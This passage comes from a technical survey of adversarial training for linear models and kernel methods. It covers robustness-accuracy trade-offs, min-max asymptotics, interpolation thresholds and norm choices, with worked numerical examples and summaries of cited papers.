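In the table's example $\gamma\approx0.94$, almost four times $\delta^2$.

### The price of robustness

The rows of the table from $\beta^\ast$ to $0.515\,\beta^\ast$ lie on the optimal trade-off curve between standard and robust risk, where no linear model can lower one without raising the other. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* derives this curve and uses the same noise, norm and radius in its plots. Shrinking the true model's weights by 20% lowers the robust risk by $0.20$ and raises the standard risk by only $0.04$. Shrinking them further, from $0.8\,\beta^\ast$ to $0.6\,\beta^\ast$, lowers the robust risk by another $0.09$ and raises the standard risk by another $0.12$.

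Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, extend the analysis to any attack norm and to correlated features. The robust risk formula stays the same with the dual norm in place of $\|b\|_2$. They prove that the weights minimizing

$$\mathbb E\big((b-\beta^\ast)\cdot x\big)^2+\delta^2\|b\|_*^2$$

have a robust risk within a constant factor of the smallest possible. In the example this rule gives $0.8\,\beta^\ast$, whose robust risk is 5% above the minimum. They also define a "free lunch" threshold, a level of standard risk above which a model need not give up any robustness. The threshold ignores constant factors too. The example reaches it at a standard risk of $1.04$, although weights with a higher standard risk are slightly more robust.

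For other attacks, the trade-off can be severe. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features with a standard deviation of $0.01$, the output is the sum of the first 100 without noise, and an attacker may change every feature by up to $0.003$. The true weights have zero standard risk, but their robust risk is $(0.003\times100)^2=0.09$. Predicting zero has a standard and robust risk of $0.01$. Any linear model that reduces the standard risk to $0.0025$ or less has a robust risk of at least $0.037$.

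### From a random problem to a few equations

The formulas so far apply to weights chosen in advance, whereas trained weights depend on the random training data. In the Euclidean case, the robust risk depends on the weights only through $\|b-\beta^\ast\|_2$ and $\|b\|_2$, so it is enough to know where these two lengths settle. The main tool is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which builds on an inequality that Gordon proved in 1988. It applies when training can be written as a minimum over the weights and a maximum over multipliers, with the random data matrix appearing only in a product of the form $v^\top Zw$. The theorem allows this product to be replaced by

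$$\|w\|_2\,(g\cdot v)+\|v\|_2\,(h\cdot w),$$

where $g$ and $h$ are two independent Gaussian vectors. If the problem is convex in the weights and concave in the multipliers, both versions have the same value in the limit, and their solutions have the same lengths. The new version is much easier to solve, because a whole random matrix has become two random vectors.

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) gives the shortest example. An input $x$ with label $y=\pm1$ is Gaussian with mean $y\mu$, where $\|\mu\|_2=V$, and its features are independent with variance 1. Let $u$ be the cosine of the angle between the weights $b$ and $\mu$. The score $y(x\cdot b)/\|b\|_2$ is Gaussian with mean $uV$ and variance 1, and a Euclidean attack of radius $\delta$ lowers it by $\delta$. The accuracy is therefore $\Phi(uV)$ on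 unaltered data and $\Phi(uV-\delta)$ under attack, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose some classifier labels every training example correctly even after the attack. Gradient descent on the attacked logistic loss then converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin, meaning the largest distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. To see whether unit-length weights can reach a margin of $t$, consider

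$$\min_w\ \max_{v\ge0,\ \|v\|_2\le1}\ \sum_i v_i\Big(t-\frac{y_i(x_i\cdot b)}{\|b\|_2}\Big),$$

where $w$ is the part of the weights at right angles to $\mu$ and has length $\sqrt{1-u^2}$. The value is zero if every example reaches the margin and positive otherwise. After the replacement, the best $w$ points against $h$, whose length is about $\sqrt p$, and contributes $-\sqrt{p(1-u^2)}$. The best $v$ puts weight only on examples that fall short, in proportion to their shortfall. A margin of $t$ is therefore possible if, for some $u$,

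$$\frac np\ \mathbb E\big[\max(0,\ t-uV+g)^2\big]\ \le\ 1-u^2,$$

with $g$ now a single standard normal variable. The largest such $t$ is the margin of the trained classifier, and the corresponding $u$ gives its accuracy. For $V=1$, where no classifier can exceed 84.1%, the solutions are as follows.

| Examples per feature | Margin $t$ | Cosine $u$ | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack, radius 0.25 |
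|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.47 | 68.0% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 70.2% | 61.0% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 71.8% | 62.8% |

Other cases need more unknowns. Regression with Euclidean attacks leads to a min-max problem in five scalars. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) reduces classification under maximum-norm attacks to a min-max problem in eight scalars. These problems have no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve them quickly. The predictions match simulations with a few hundred to a thousand features.

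### Regression: helpful with little data, costly with a lot

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* reports that, with fewer examples than features, training with a small or moderate radius lowers the standard risk, most strongly when $n/p$ is just below 1. With ten examples per feature, the standard risk barely changes at first and then rises as the radius grows.

Shrinking the least-squares weights has a similar effect. With two examples per feature, noise variance 1 and true weights of norm 1, halving the least-squares weights lowers their standard risk from $2$ to $1.5$. With ten examples per feature, the best shrinkage lowers it only from $1.11$ to $1.10$. Adversarial training also pulls the weights toward zero, which removes estimation noise when there is a lot of it and otherwise mostly removes signal.

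Least squares is also fragile. In this example its robust risk is $2.05\,n/(n-p)$, or $4.10$ with two examples per feature, about twice the risk of predicting zero. As $n/p$ grows, adversarial training reaches every point on the best possible trade-off curve, given a suitable training radius for each point. This radius generally differs from the attack radius at test time.

The standard risk of least squares peaks sharply near $n=p$. Adversarial training keeps this peak but moves it to models with more features per example as the radius grows.

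### Classification: the shape of the attack matters

In the Gaussian mixture with Euclidean attacks, the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy disappears because both increase with the cosine $u$. A classifier depends only on the direction of its weights, so shrinking the weights does not make it more robust. Taheri and colleagues point out that the training radius that gives the best direction is therefore best for every test radius.

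Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that the training radius has no effect on standard accuracy when the data remain separable under attack. The attack lowers every margin of a unit weight vector by the same amount, so the direction with the largest margin doesn't change. Once the radius is too large for separation, standard accuracy rises with the radius at every ratio they tried.

Adversarial training improves the classifier here because strong attacks push the weights toward the average of $y_ix_i$ over the training set, a good estimate of $\mu$, and make the classifier rely less on the few examples nearest the boundary. With one example per feature and $V=1$, the data stop being separable at a radius of $0.77$, where accuracy is 70.2%. The weights become zero at a radius of $1.41$, the length of the average vector. Just below that radius, they point in almost the same direction as the average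 vector, which has an accuracy of 76.0%.

In simulations with 400 features and 100 trials per point, the same authors observe a different pattern for maximum-norm attacks. Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy while the data are separable. At larger radii, standard accuracy rises and then falls again, with a turning point that depends on $n/p$. A large radius sets the weights of features with small averages to zero, which eventually discards too much information.

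Taheri and colleagues ran similar tests with the hinge loss, 200 features and a slight ridge penalty. They divide the maximum-norm radius by $\sqrt p$, so a nominal radius of $0.5$ allows a change of about $0.035$ in each feature. Without this scaling, the total effect of many small changes would overwhelm the signal as $p$ grows. The errors with and without attack both fell steadily as data were added, and the error under attack approached the lowest any classifier could reach. The best training radius was usually larger than the test radius, especially with little data.

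### Attacks concentrated on some features

When all features have the same variance and the same exposure to attack, abundant data make adversarial training unnecessary. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* for labels given by the sign of a noisy linear function of the inputs, with a ridge penalty and attacks limited by an ellipsoid. Adversarial and ordinary training then differ in error by at most a constant times $p/n$, and training with any attack radius recovers the true direction as $n/p$ grows.

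This changes when features differ from one another. Tanner and colleagues split the error under attack into the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly but an attacker can make it mislabel. They consider two blocks of features, one of which has a larger variance and is therefore harder to attack. Training against attacks that focus more on the vulnerable block raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error. The total error falls if the attack at test time is weak enough. In their experiments, protecting all features equally worked well, because the vulnerable features lose most of their influence even then.

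The trade-off also depends on whether the attacked features matter for the label. If the attack acts mainly on irrelevant features, a large enough training radius removes their weights, and the boundary error falls to zero without a loss of accuracy. If the attack acts along the true weights, one training radius is best, and it has to be found by validation.

Tanner and colleagues also checked whether a ridge penalty could replace adversarial training. For each training radius, they tuned the ridge coefficient to minimize the clean error, but the errors still differed from those of adversarial training. For small radii, the attacked loss is close to the ordinary loss plus a norm and a squared norm of the weights, but the coefficients of these two terms depend on the data.

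### Which penalty to add

Adversarial training is often combined with a separate penalty, and the earlier complexity bounds suggested using the dual of the attack norm. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact errors for many combinations of attack and penalty, so this advice can be tested. When the penalty is a sum of powers of the absolute weights, the error in the high-dimensional limit depends only on the learned weights' Euclidean norm, dual norm and alignment with the true weights.

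The experiments in the 2024 preprint use maximum-norm attacks, and the simulations have 1,000 features. Vilucchio and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty, so the comparison concerns only the penalties' shapes. When data were scarce, penalizing the sum of absolute weights gave a lower error under attack than penalizing the sum of their squares or cubes. As $n/p$ approached zero, the boundary error vanished only with the absolute-weight penalty. Its advantage over the squared penalty was largest for strong attacks and few examples.

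The dual norm is not always the best choice. With one example per feature and no attack, the squared penalty was best, as expected for Gaussian data with dense true weights. As the radius grew, the best exponent moved smoothly from 2 to 1. For an attack limited by an ellipsoid, the penalty built from the inverse matrix had the lowest error under attack, and its advantage grew with the radius. The preprint called the benefits of the dual norm "significant", but the 2026 version drops that word.

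### Errors during training

The formulas above describe the end of training. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) tracks the error throughout stochastic gradient descent that uses one new example per step. When the number of features is large, the robust risk closely follows a curve that solves a system of differential equations, and random differences between runs become negligible.

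For the squared loss, Sabelli shows that training against a Euclidean attack behaves like ordinary least squares with a learning rate and ridge penalty that change during training. Both depend on the ratio of the weights' norm to the square root of the standard risk. If that ratio converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem, and with very small steps the ridge coefficient is the $\gamma$ given above.

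The attack also makes the learning rate harder to choose. Without an attack or noise, the true weights fit every example exactly, so the steps are zero at those weights, and training with a suitable constant rate always moves closer to them. Under attack, even the best weights leave errors on individual examples, so the steps there are not zero. Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees steady progress toward the best weights.

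### When more data makes a robust model worse

Taheri and colleagues found that errors fell steadily as data were added, but this is not a general rule. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), Min, Chen and Karbasi identify three regimes. Against a weak adversary, more data always lowers the robust model's test loss. Against a strong one, more data raises it, except perhaps at the beginning. Against an adversary of intermediate strength, the loss can fall, rise and fall again.

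They use a linear loss, $-y(x\cdot b)$, which makes the effect easy to reproduce. If every weight must lie between $-1$ and $1$, training against a maximum-norm attack sets the weight of feature $j$ to $1$ if the average of $y_ix_{ij}$ is above the attack radius, to $-1$ if it is below minus the radius, and to zero otherwise.

Suppose a feature averages $0.3$ times the label, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the radius is $0.5$. With four training examples, the sample average is noisy enough that the feature's expected weight is $0.29$. With 100 examples, the average is almost always below $0.5$, and the expected weight falls to $0.02$. So more data removes a feature that helps on unaltered inputs. Ten such features and one that averages $0.6$ reproduce the intermediate pattern, with an expected value of $y(x\cdot b)$ of $1.21$ for four examples, $0.56$ for 200 and $0.60$ for 1,000.

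In this calculation, more data harms performance only on unaltered inputs. Under attack, dropping such features is the correct response, as in the game that Balcan and colleagues analyze. The linear loss also exaggerates the effect because it rewards a larger margin without limit. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi stress that nonlinear losses can behave very differently.

### How much depends on Gaussian inputs

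The Gaussian assumption affects the robust risk through the average absolute residual. Suppose the true model's noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, which has the same variance as before. The average absolute residual is then $1$ instead of $0.80$, and the robust risk at radius $0.5$ rises from $2.05$ to $2.25$. If the noise is instead zero 90% of the time and $\pm3.16$ otherwise, the variance is still $1$, but the robust risk falls to $1.57$, which makes the true model better than predicting zero.

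There is more reason to trust the Gaussian assumption for the inputs. A prediction is a sum over many features, and if no single feature dominates, the sum is close to Gaussian even when the features are not. Researchers have proved this kind of universality for many problems without an attack. Simulations by Taheri and colleagues suggest that their results extend to other distributions without heavy tails. Vilucchio and colleagues leave a proof for adversarial training outside the scope of their paper. Tanner and colleagues observed that protecting vulnerable features had a similar effect on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST.

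The argument is weakest when a few features largely determine the prediction. If a spam filter puts large weights on a few rare words, its score is usually near zero and occasionally very large, so a Gaussian describes it poorly. Training against maximum-norm attacks and penalizing the sum of absolute weights both favor such sparse classifiers.

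## From 2021: more parameters than data

When a linear model has more features than examples, it can usually fit the training data exactly. The wheat problem, for instance, has 55,067 genetic markers for 504 lines of wheat. If the training inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many weight vectors give zero training error, but their errors under attack differ.

Suppose there is one training example, with input $(2,1)$ and output $5$. The following weights all fit it exactly.

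| Weights | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 3 |
| (0, 5) | 5.00 | 5 |

A weight vector that fits the training data exactly is called an interpolator. The first row is the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and the second is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. If an attacker can change each feature of a new input by $0.1$, the predictions can move by up to $0.25$, $0.3$ and $0.5$, respectively.

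### The interpolation threshold

For any interpolator $b$, the attacked error on every training example is $\delta\|b\|_*$. The best interpolator for adversarial training is therefore the one with the smallest dual norm, $\hat b$. A model that accepts some training error in exchange for smaller weights could still do better. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that below a certain attack radius no such model does, and they show how to compute that radius. (Ribeiro and colleagues had published a version of the theorem in 2022.)

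The radius comes from the dual of the minimum-norm problem, which has one variable $\alpha_i$ for each example:

$$\max_\alpha\ \alpha\cdot y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|X^\top\alpha\|\le1 .$$

The constraint uses the norm that limits the attack, and the maximum equals $\|\hat b\|_*$. If $\hat\alpha$ is the solution, the minimum-norm interpolator minimizes the adversarial training loss if and only if

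$$\delta\ \le\ \bar\delta=\frac{1}{n\,\max_i|\hat\alpha_i|} .$$

(If there are several dual solutions, the one whose largest entry is smallest gives the threshold.)

To see that the interpolator is optimal below the threshold, take any other weights $b$ with residuals $r$. Since $y=Xb+r$,

$$\|\hat b\|_*=\hat\alpha\cdot y=(X^\top\hat\alpha)\cdot b+\hat\alpha\cdot r\ \le\ \|b\|_*+\max_i|\hat\alpha_i|\sum_i|r_i| .$$

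Multiplying by $\delta\le\bar\delta$ gives

$$\delta\|\hat b\|_*\ \le\ \delta\|b\|_*+\frac1n\sum_i|r_i| .$$

The right-hand side is the average attacked error at $b$. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the average attacked squared loss at $b$ is at least $\delta^2\|\hat b\|_*^2$, which is the loss at $\hat b$.

Above the threshold, giving up the exact fit lowers the total squared loss on attacked data. The number $|\hat\alpha_i|$ is the rate at which the smallest possible norm falls as the model is allowed to miss example $i$. Missing it by a small $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon$ to that example's attacked error but reduces all $n$ attacked errors by $\delta|\hat\alpha_i|\varepsilon$. Since the attacked errors are all equal at the interpolator, the total squared loss falls when $n\delta|\hat\alpha_i|>1$. The threshold is the value of $\delta$ above which this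 holds for at least one example.

### A jump instead of a gradual approach

The simplest case is one example with an input $x$ of Euclidean length 1 and the output 1. The best weights are a multiple $a$ of $x$, and the attacked error under Euclidean attacks is

$$|1-a|+\delta|a| .$$

For $a$ between 0 and 1 this equals $1-(1-\delta)a$, which is linear in $a$, so the minimum is at $a=1$, the exact fit, when $\delta<1$ and at $a=0$ when $\delta>1$. The solution therefore jumps from the exact fit to zero at $\delta=1$, the smallest radius at which the adversary can erase the input.

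With more examples, there is usually a range of radii where the solution neither fits the data exactly nor is zero. Without its third example, the small data set has inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and outputs $3$ and $1$. For maximum-norm attacks the dual solution is $(1,1)$, so the threshold is $1/2$. Adversarial training keeps the weights $(3,1)$ up to that radius. Just above it, the solution is close to $(2,0)$, which misses both outputs by 1. The solution then shrinks as the radius grows and reaches zero at $0.75$.

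On the same data, the lasso and ridge regression fit neither example exactly at any positive penalty. In general, they approach minimum-norm interpolators only as the penalty goes to zero. Adversarial training reaches a minimum-norm interpolator at a positive radius, because the adversarial loss has a kink wherever the model fits an example exactly.

Ribeiro and colleagues observed the jump in simulations with 60 examples and 200 independent Gaussian features. As they weakened the penalty, the training errors of ridge regression and the lasso fell gradually, while that of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the computed threshold. The same happened on the wheat data and on features that were noisy readings of a hidden variable.

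With 1,000 markers, tuned versions of the lasso and maximum-norm adversarial training predicted new wheat lines much better than the model that fit the training data exactly with the smallest sum of absolute weights. The difference nearly disappeared as the number of markers grew. With many markers, that model also predicted better than the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm.

### What the threshold implies for new inputs

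A large threshold also limits the damage an attack can do on new data. Let $\delta_{\text{test}}$ be the attack radius at test time. For any weights, the attack raises the root mean squared error by at most $\delta_{\text{test}}\|b\|_*$. For the minimum-norm interpolator, $\|\hat b\|_*=\hat\alpha\cdot y$ is at most $\max_i|\hat\alpha_i|\sum_i|y_i|$, so the increase is at most

$$\frac{\delta_{\text{test}}}{\bar\delta}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|y_i| .$$

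Ribeiro and colleagues state a slightly tighter version that uses the root of the attacked training loss at radius $\bar\delta$ instead of the average absolute output. Both can be computed from the training data.

For Euclidean attacks, independent Gaussian features of variance 1 and outputs without noise, the threshold is roughly

$$\bar\delta\approx\frac{\sqrt{p/n-1}}{m},$$

where $p$ is the number of features and $m$ is the largest absolute value among $n$ standard normal draws. With 60 examples $m$ is about $2.5$, so 200 features give a threshold of about $0.6$. The inputs have a length of about 14, so this is 4% of their length. An attack of 1% of the length then adds at most a quarter of the average absolute output to the error.

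As Ribeiro and colleagues added features in their experiments, the threshold grew faster than the typical size of the inputs, and the interpolators became more robust. This result depends on measuring the attack in the dual of the norm that the interpolator minimizes.

### When the norms do not match

Gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero weights, converges to the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm. An attacker may instead be able to change every feature a little, in which case the sum of absolute weights determines the damage. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, study how the two norms change as features are added. Their starting point is that the robust risk always lies between one and two times

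$$R+\delta^2\|b\|_*^2,$$

where $R$ is the standard risk. Known results about the standard risk and the size of the weights therefore give the robust risk to within a factor of two.

Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, the true weights have norm 1 and the outputs have noise of variance 1. In the high-dimensional limit, the squared Euclidean norm of the minimum-norm weights converges to

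$$\frac np+\frac n{p-n},$$

which goes to zero as $p$ grows. The sum of absolute weights does not. In experiments, Ribeiro and Schön found that when they projected the true weights onto the span of the inputs, the sum of the absolute values stayed near $0.8\sqrt n$ however many features there were. They leave this as a conjecture. The constant is what one would expect if the projected weights were roughly Gaussian, since it is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable.

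The effect on robustness depends on the scale of the features. The table gives approximate norms for 100 examples, first with features of variance 1 and then with the same features divided by $\sqrt p$, which keeps the typical length of an input at 1.

| Features | Euclidean norm, variance 1 | Sum of absolute weights, variance 1 | Euclidean norm, length 1 | Sum of absolute weights, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
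| 200 | 1.22 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 195 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 11.6 | 14.5 | 367 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 11.3 | 14.2 | 1,130 |

The two scales describe the same predictions but differ in what a fixed attack radius means. The first scale applies if the attacker can change each feature by a fixed fraction of its typical size, and extra features then do not make the model more fragile to maximum-norm attacks. The second applies if the radius stays fixed while the individual features get smaller, and the damage from these attacks then grows like $\sqrt p$. On the second scale, more training examples also make the model more fragile to Euclidean attacks, because the norm levels off at about $\sqrt{2n}$.

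Adding features can drive the standard risk to zero while the attacked risk grows without limit. Ribeiro and Schön adapt an example from earlier work on robustness and accuracy. The output has variance 1, and every feature equals the output divided by $\sqrt p$ plus independent noise of variance $1/p$. With a weight of $1/\sqrt p$ on each feature, the noise averages out and the standard risk is $1/p$. At 10,000 features, the standard risk is only $0.0001$. But the absolute weights add up to $\sqrt p = 100$, so changing every feature by $0.01$ moves the prediction by 1, as much as the typical output. Minimum-norm interpolators trained on such data behaved the same way.

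A similar pattern appeared with 200 examples whose features were noisy readings of 20 hidden variables. Adding features kept lowering the standard risk and the risk under Euclidean attacks, but it kept raising the risk under maximum-norm attacks.

Ribeiro and colleagues' bound for the mismatched case has an extra factor of $\sqrt p$, consistent with these results. Adversarial training against maximum-norm attacks avoids the mismatch because, below its threshold, it returns the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

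### A good radius is above the threshold

An interpolator also fits the noise in the outputs, which is a reason not to train with a radius below the interpolation threshold. For maximum-norm attacks, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a radius that does not depend on the noise level, a multiple of $\|X^\top\varepsilon\|_\infty/\|\varepsilon\|_1$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. They show that this radius is above the threshold for large samples. If it were not, their error bound, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows, would apply to the minimum-norm interpolator. But an interpolator's predictions on the training inputs differ from the noiseless outputs by exactly the noise. The average squared difference therefore stays at the noise variance, which contradicts the bound once $n$ is large enough.

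On the wheat data, Ribeiro and colleagues used a multiple of $0.5$ with randomly drawn noise, and adversarial training predicted about as well as a lasso tuned by five-fold cross-validation.

The faster rate of order $s\ln p/n$ that Xie and Huo prove for $s$ nonzero true weights needs an assumption about the inputs, the restricted eigenvalue condition. Let $v$ be a change in the weights that falls mostly on $s$ features, meaning that the absolute changes on all other features add up to at most three times those on the $s$ features. The condition requires that every such change moves the predictions noticeably:

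$$\frac{\|Xv\|_2}{\sqrt n}\ \ge\ \gamma\|v\|_2$$

for some $\gamma>0$. With more features than examples, some changes $v$ have no effect on the training predictions at all. The condition excludes those that are nearly sparse, because the data could not tell such changes apart from the true weights.

Under this condition, and with a radius of at least $2\|X^\top\varepsilon\|_\infty/\|\varepsilon\|_1$, their bound on the prediction error is

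$$\frac1{2n}\|X(\hat b-\beta^\ast)\|_2^2\ \le\ 3\delta^2s\,\max\Big\{\frac{9}{\gamma^2}\Big(\frac{\|\varepsilon\|_1}{n}\Big)^2,\ 164\,\|\beta^\ast\|_2^2\Big\},$$

where $\hat b$ now stands for the trained weights and $\beta^\ast$ for the true ones. The first term in the maximum falls with the noise, but the second does not. A radius that ignores the noise level therefore has a cost when there is little noise, since the attack shrinks the weights anyway. The two-example data set has this problem. If its outputs are free of noise, the true weights are $(3,1)$, but training at a radius of $0.6$ gives $(1.15,\,0)$.

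Xie and Huo tested the rate on 500 features, eight of which had nonzero true weights, between $0.1$ and $1.05$. The prediction error fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as they raised the sample size $n$ from 50 to 400. At 400 examples, all eight estimated weights were still $0.02$ to $0.04$ too small.

They also study attacks in which the change within each group of features has a limited Euclidean length. This suits features that belong together, such as indicators for the levels of one category. The penalty inside the loss is then a weighted sum of the lengths of the groups' weight vectors, so whole groups drop out. If the nonzero weights fill a few groups, the error bound is smaller, and in the simulations this version predicted better.

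### Harm from interpolation without noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) show in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that fitting noise-free data exactly can reduce robustness. They use independent Gaussian features and noise-free outputs $y=x\cdot\beta^\ast$, with $\|\beta^\ast\|_2=1$. Their attacker can change $x$ only at right angles to $\beta^\ast$, which leaves the true output unchanged, so a model with the true weights would be immune.

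With more features than examples, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of $\beta^\ast$ onto the span of the training inputs. It has a part along $\beta^\ast$, which is too short, and a perpendicular part, which comes from the particular sample. The attacker can exploit only the perpendicular part. With four times as many features as examples, the part along $\beta^\ast$ has length $0.25$ and the perpendicular part has length $0.43$.

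Ridge regression shrinks both the harmful part and the useful part, but at first it shrinks the harmful part faster. The standard risk weighs errors in the two parts equally, so the best penalty without an attack is zero. Under attack, the harmful part counts for more, and a positive penalty is best. For an attack radius of $0.4$, the asymptotic formula of Donhauser and colleagues gives the following risks, with the ridge penalty added to the average squared loss.

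| Model | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge regression, coefficient 4 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Zero weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The interpolator is slightly worse under attack than a model that always predicts zero.

This is consistent with the theorem about the interpolation threshold, which concerns the worst-case loss on the training examples. The interpolator minimizes that loss at small radii. Donhauser and colleagues instead measure the loss on new inputs under attack. Their interpolator has large errors on new inputs even though its training errors are zero.

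They also write that ordinary adversarial training prevents interpolation in regression and acts much like a ridge penalty. They mean that the attacked training loss cannot reach zero, which is correct because it still equals $\delta^2\|b\|_2^2$ at an exact fit. But below the threshold, the unattacked training errors are all zero. With 1,000 examples and 4,000 features, the formula above puts the threshold at about $0.51$, so adversarial training with Euclidean attacks of radius $0.4$ returns the interpolator, with its robust risk of $1.02$. Matching the training radius to the test radius therefore gives no protection in this case. Only a training radius above the threshold moves the solution away from the exact fit.

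### Noisy outputs and any interpolator

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, rule out the possibility that other interpolators are more robust than the one with the smallest norm when the data are noisy. Their setting is different, because the true function is smooth, the number of input variables is fixed and the model can be any function. Without an attack, some interpolators in this setting converge to the true function as fast as any method can. They follow a smooth estimate almost everywhere, with narrow spikes at the training inputs to match the noisy outputs.

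An attacker who can move a new input a small distance can move it onto a spike. The attacked error of any interpolator is then at least of the order of the largest squared noise among the training examples within reach. This maximum tends to grow with more data, because more training examples are within reach. With noise of variance 1, its expected value is $1.6$ among two examples and about $9$ among 200. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. It disappears if the model is allowed a large enough error on the training outputs.

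Linear models can't form spikes in the original inputs, so this result does not transfer directly. Peng and Yang cite a related 2024 finding by Hao and Zhang for linear regression. When the minimum-norm interpolator fits noise but its standard risk still approaches the best possible, its risk under attack can grow without limit.

### Classification: where gradient descent ends up

In regression, the attack norm determines the solution. In classification with data that stay separable under attack, the attacked logistic loss has no minimum, so the training algorithm determines the direction of the weights. Gradient descent leads to the classifier with the largest margin under attack, as in the Gaussian mixture with Euclidean attacks. Donhauser and colleagues credit the proof to a 2020 paper by Li and colleagues. For maximum-norm attacks, this classifier solves

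$$\min_b\ \|b\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(x_i\cdot b)-\delta\|b\|_1\ge1\ \text{ for all }i .$$

The sum of absolute weights in this problem comes from the attack, and the Euclidean norm comes from gradient descent. Suppose the only example is a positive one at $(2,1)$. Without an attack, the weights end up in the direction $(2,1)$. At a radius of $0.5$, the worst version of the example is $(1.5,\,0.5)$, and the weights end up in the direction $(3,1)$. From a radius of 1 on, the attacker can erase the second feature, and its weight is zero. In regression, the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights would use only the first feature at any radius below the threshold.

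Running gradient descent to this limit can also be harmful without noise. Donhauser and colleagues drew 1,000 examples with 8,000 features and labeled each by the sign of its first feature. They trained against maximum-norm attacks of radius $0.1$. Adding a ridge penalty or stopping early gave lower errors on new data, with and without an attack, than training to the limit. Once the penalty was weak enough for the classifier to label every attacked training example correctly, weakening it further kept raising both errors.

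The attack could have been part of the cause, since a change of $0.1$ in the first feature alters the true label of about 8% of the examples. Donhauser and colleagues repeated the experiment with attacks that do not change the first feature, and the results were similar.

They suggest an explanation based on the sparsity of the weights. With so many features, the training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other. To get a large margin on every example, the classifier has to give each example its own contribution to the weights, which spreads the weights over many irrelevant features and increases the sum of absolute weights. A strong ridge penalty instead favors a large average margin, which the first feature alone can provide. In simulations, the sum of absolute weights divided by their Euclidean length closely tracked the error under attack.

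Flipping some of the training labels can also lower that error, if it makes the attacked data non-separable and so keeps gradient descent away from the maximum-margin direction. A well-tuned ridge penalty did better at every noise level tested.

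## Kernels and networks with fixed features

Many results for linear models also hold for nonlinear models whose nonlinearity comes from a fixed transformation of the input. Such a model computes features $\Phi(x)$ and predicts $\Phi(x)\cdot w$, and training chooses only the weights $w$. For example, with a scalar input $x$ and the features $\Phi(x)=(1,\sqrt2\,x,\,x^2)$, the prediction is quadratic in $x$ but linear in $w$.

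The equivalence between robustness and a penalty also holds when an adversary changes the features, but real attackers change inputs.

### The support vector machine with a kernel

A kernel is a function that gives the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors, $k(x,x')=\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$. For the quadratic features above, it is $(1+xx')^2$. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2}$ corresponds to infinitely many features. With a norm penalty, the best weights are a combination of the training examples' features, $w=\sum_i\alpha_i\Phi(x_i)$. Both the predictions and the norm $\|w\|$ then depend only on kernel values, so there is no need to compute the features.

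The proof that links the support vector machine to a shared budget uses only inner products, so Xu and colleagues can repeat it in feature space. If no linear classifier separates the transformed examples, then for every $w$

$$\sup_{\sum_i\|d_i\|\le c}\ \sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,(\Phi(x_i)+d_i)\cdot w\big)=\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,\Phi(x_i)\cdot w\big)+c\|w\| .$$

The standard kernel machine penalizes the squared norm, which is path equivalent, so it protects against some total change in the features.

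With a Gaussian kernel, however, the transformed examples are separable whenever the inputs are all different. The matrix of kernel values between training inputs is then invertible, so for any labels, some choice of the $\alpha_i$ reproduces them exactly. The penalized loss is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

As in the linear case, this matters only for small budgets. For example, with $\gamma=1$, the feature vectors of a positive example at $0$ and a negative one at $1$ are $1.12$ apart, so the classes remain separable as long as no feature vector moves more than $0.56$. For budgets below $0.56$, some weights have zero worst-case loss and the two problems have different solutions, while above $0.56$ the solutions agree. In a larger data set, the limit is at most half the distance between the closest two feature vectors with opposite labels. If two inputs with opposite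 labels are $0.1$ apart, the limit is at most $0.07$.

### From input changes to feature changes

To compare the two kinds of attack, expand the squared distance between two feature vectors:

$$\|\Phi(x+d)-\Phi(x)\|^2=k(x+d,x+d)+k(x,x)-2k(x,x+d).$$

Xu and colleagues assume that a small input change $d$ moves the features by at most $\sqrt{f(\|d\|_2^2)}$, where $f$ is continuous, never decreases and satisfies $f(0)=0$. A classifier that withstands feature changes of that size therefore also withstands the corresponding input changes. Any continuous kernel on a closed and bounded region meets this condition.

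For the Gaussian kernel, the distance is exactly $\sqrt{2-2e^{-\gamma\|d\|_2^2}}$. With $\gamma=1$ it takes the following values.

| Input change | Feature change |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.41 |

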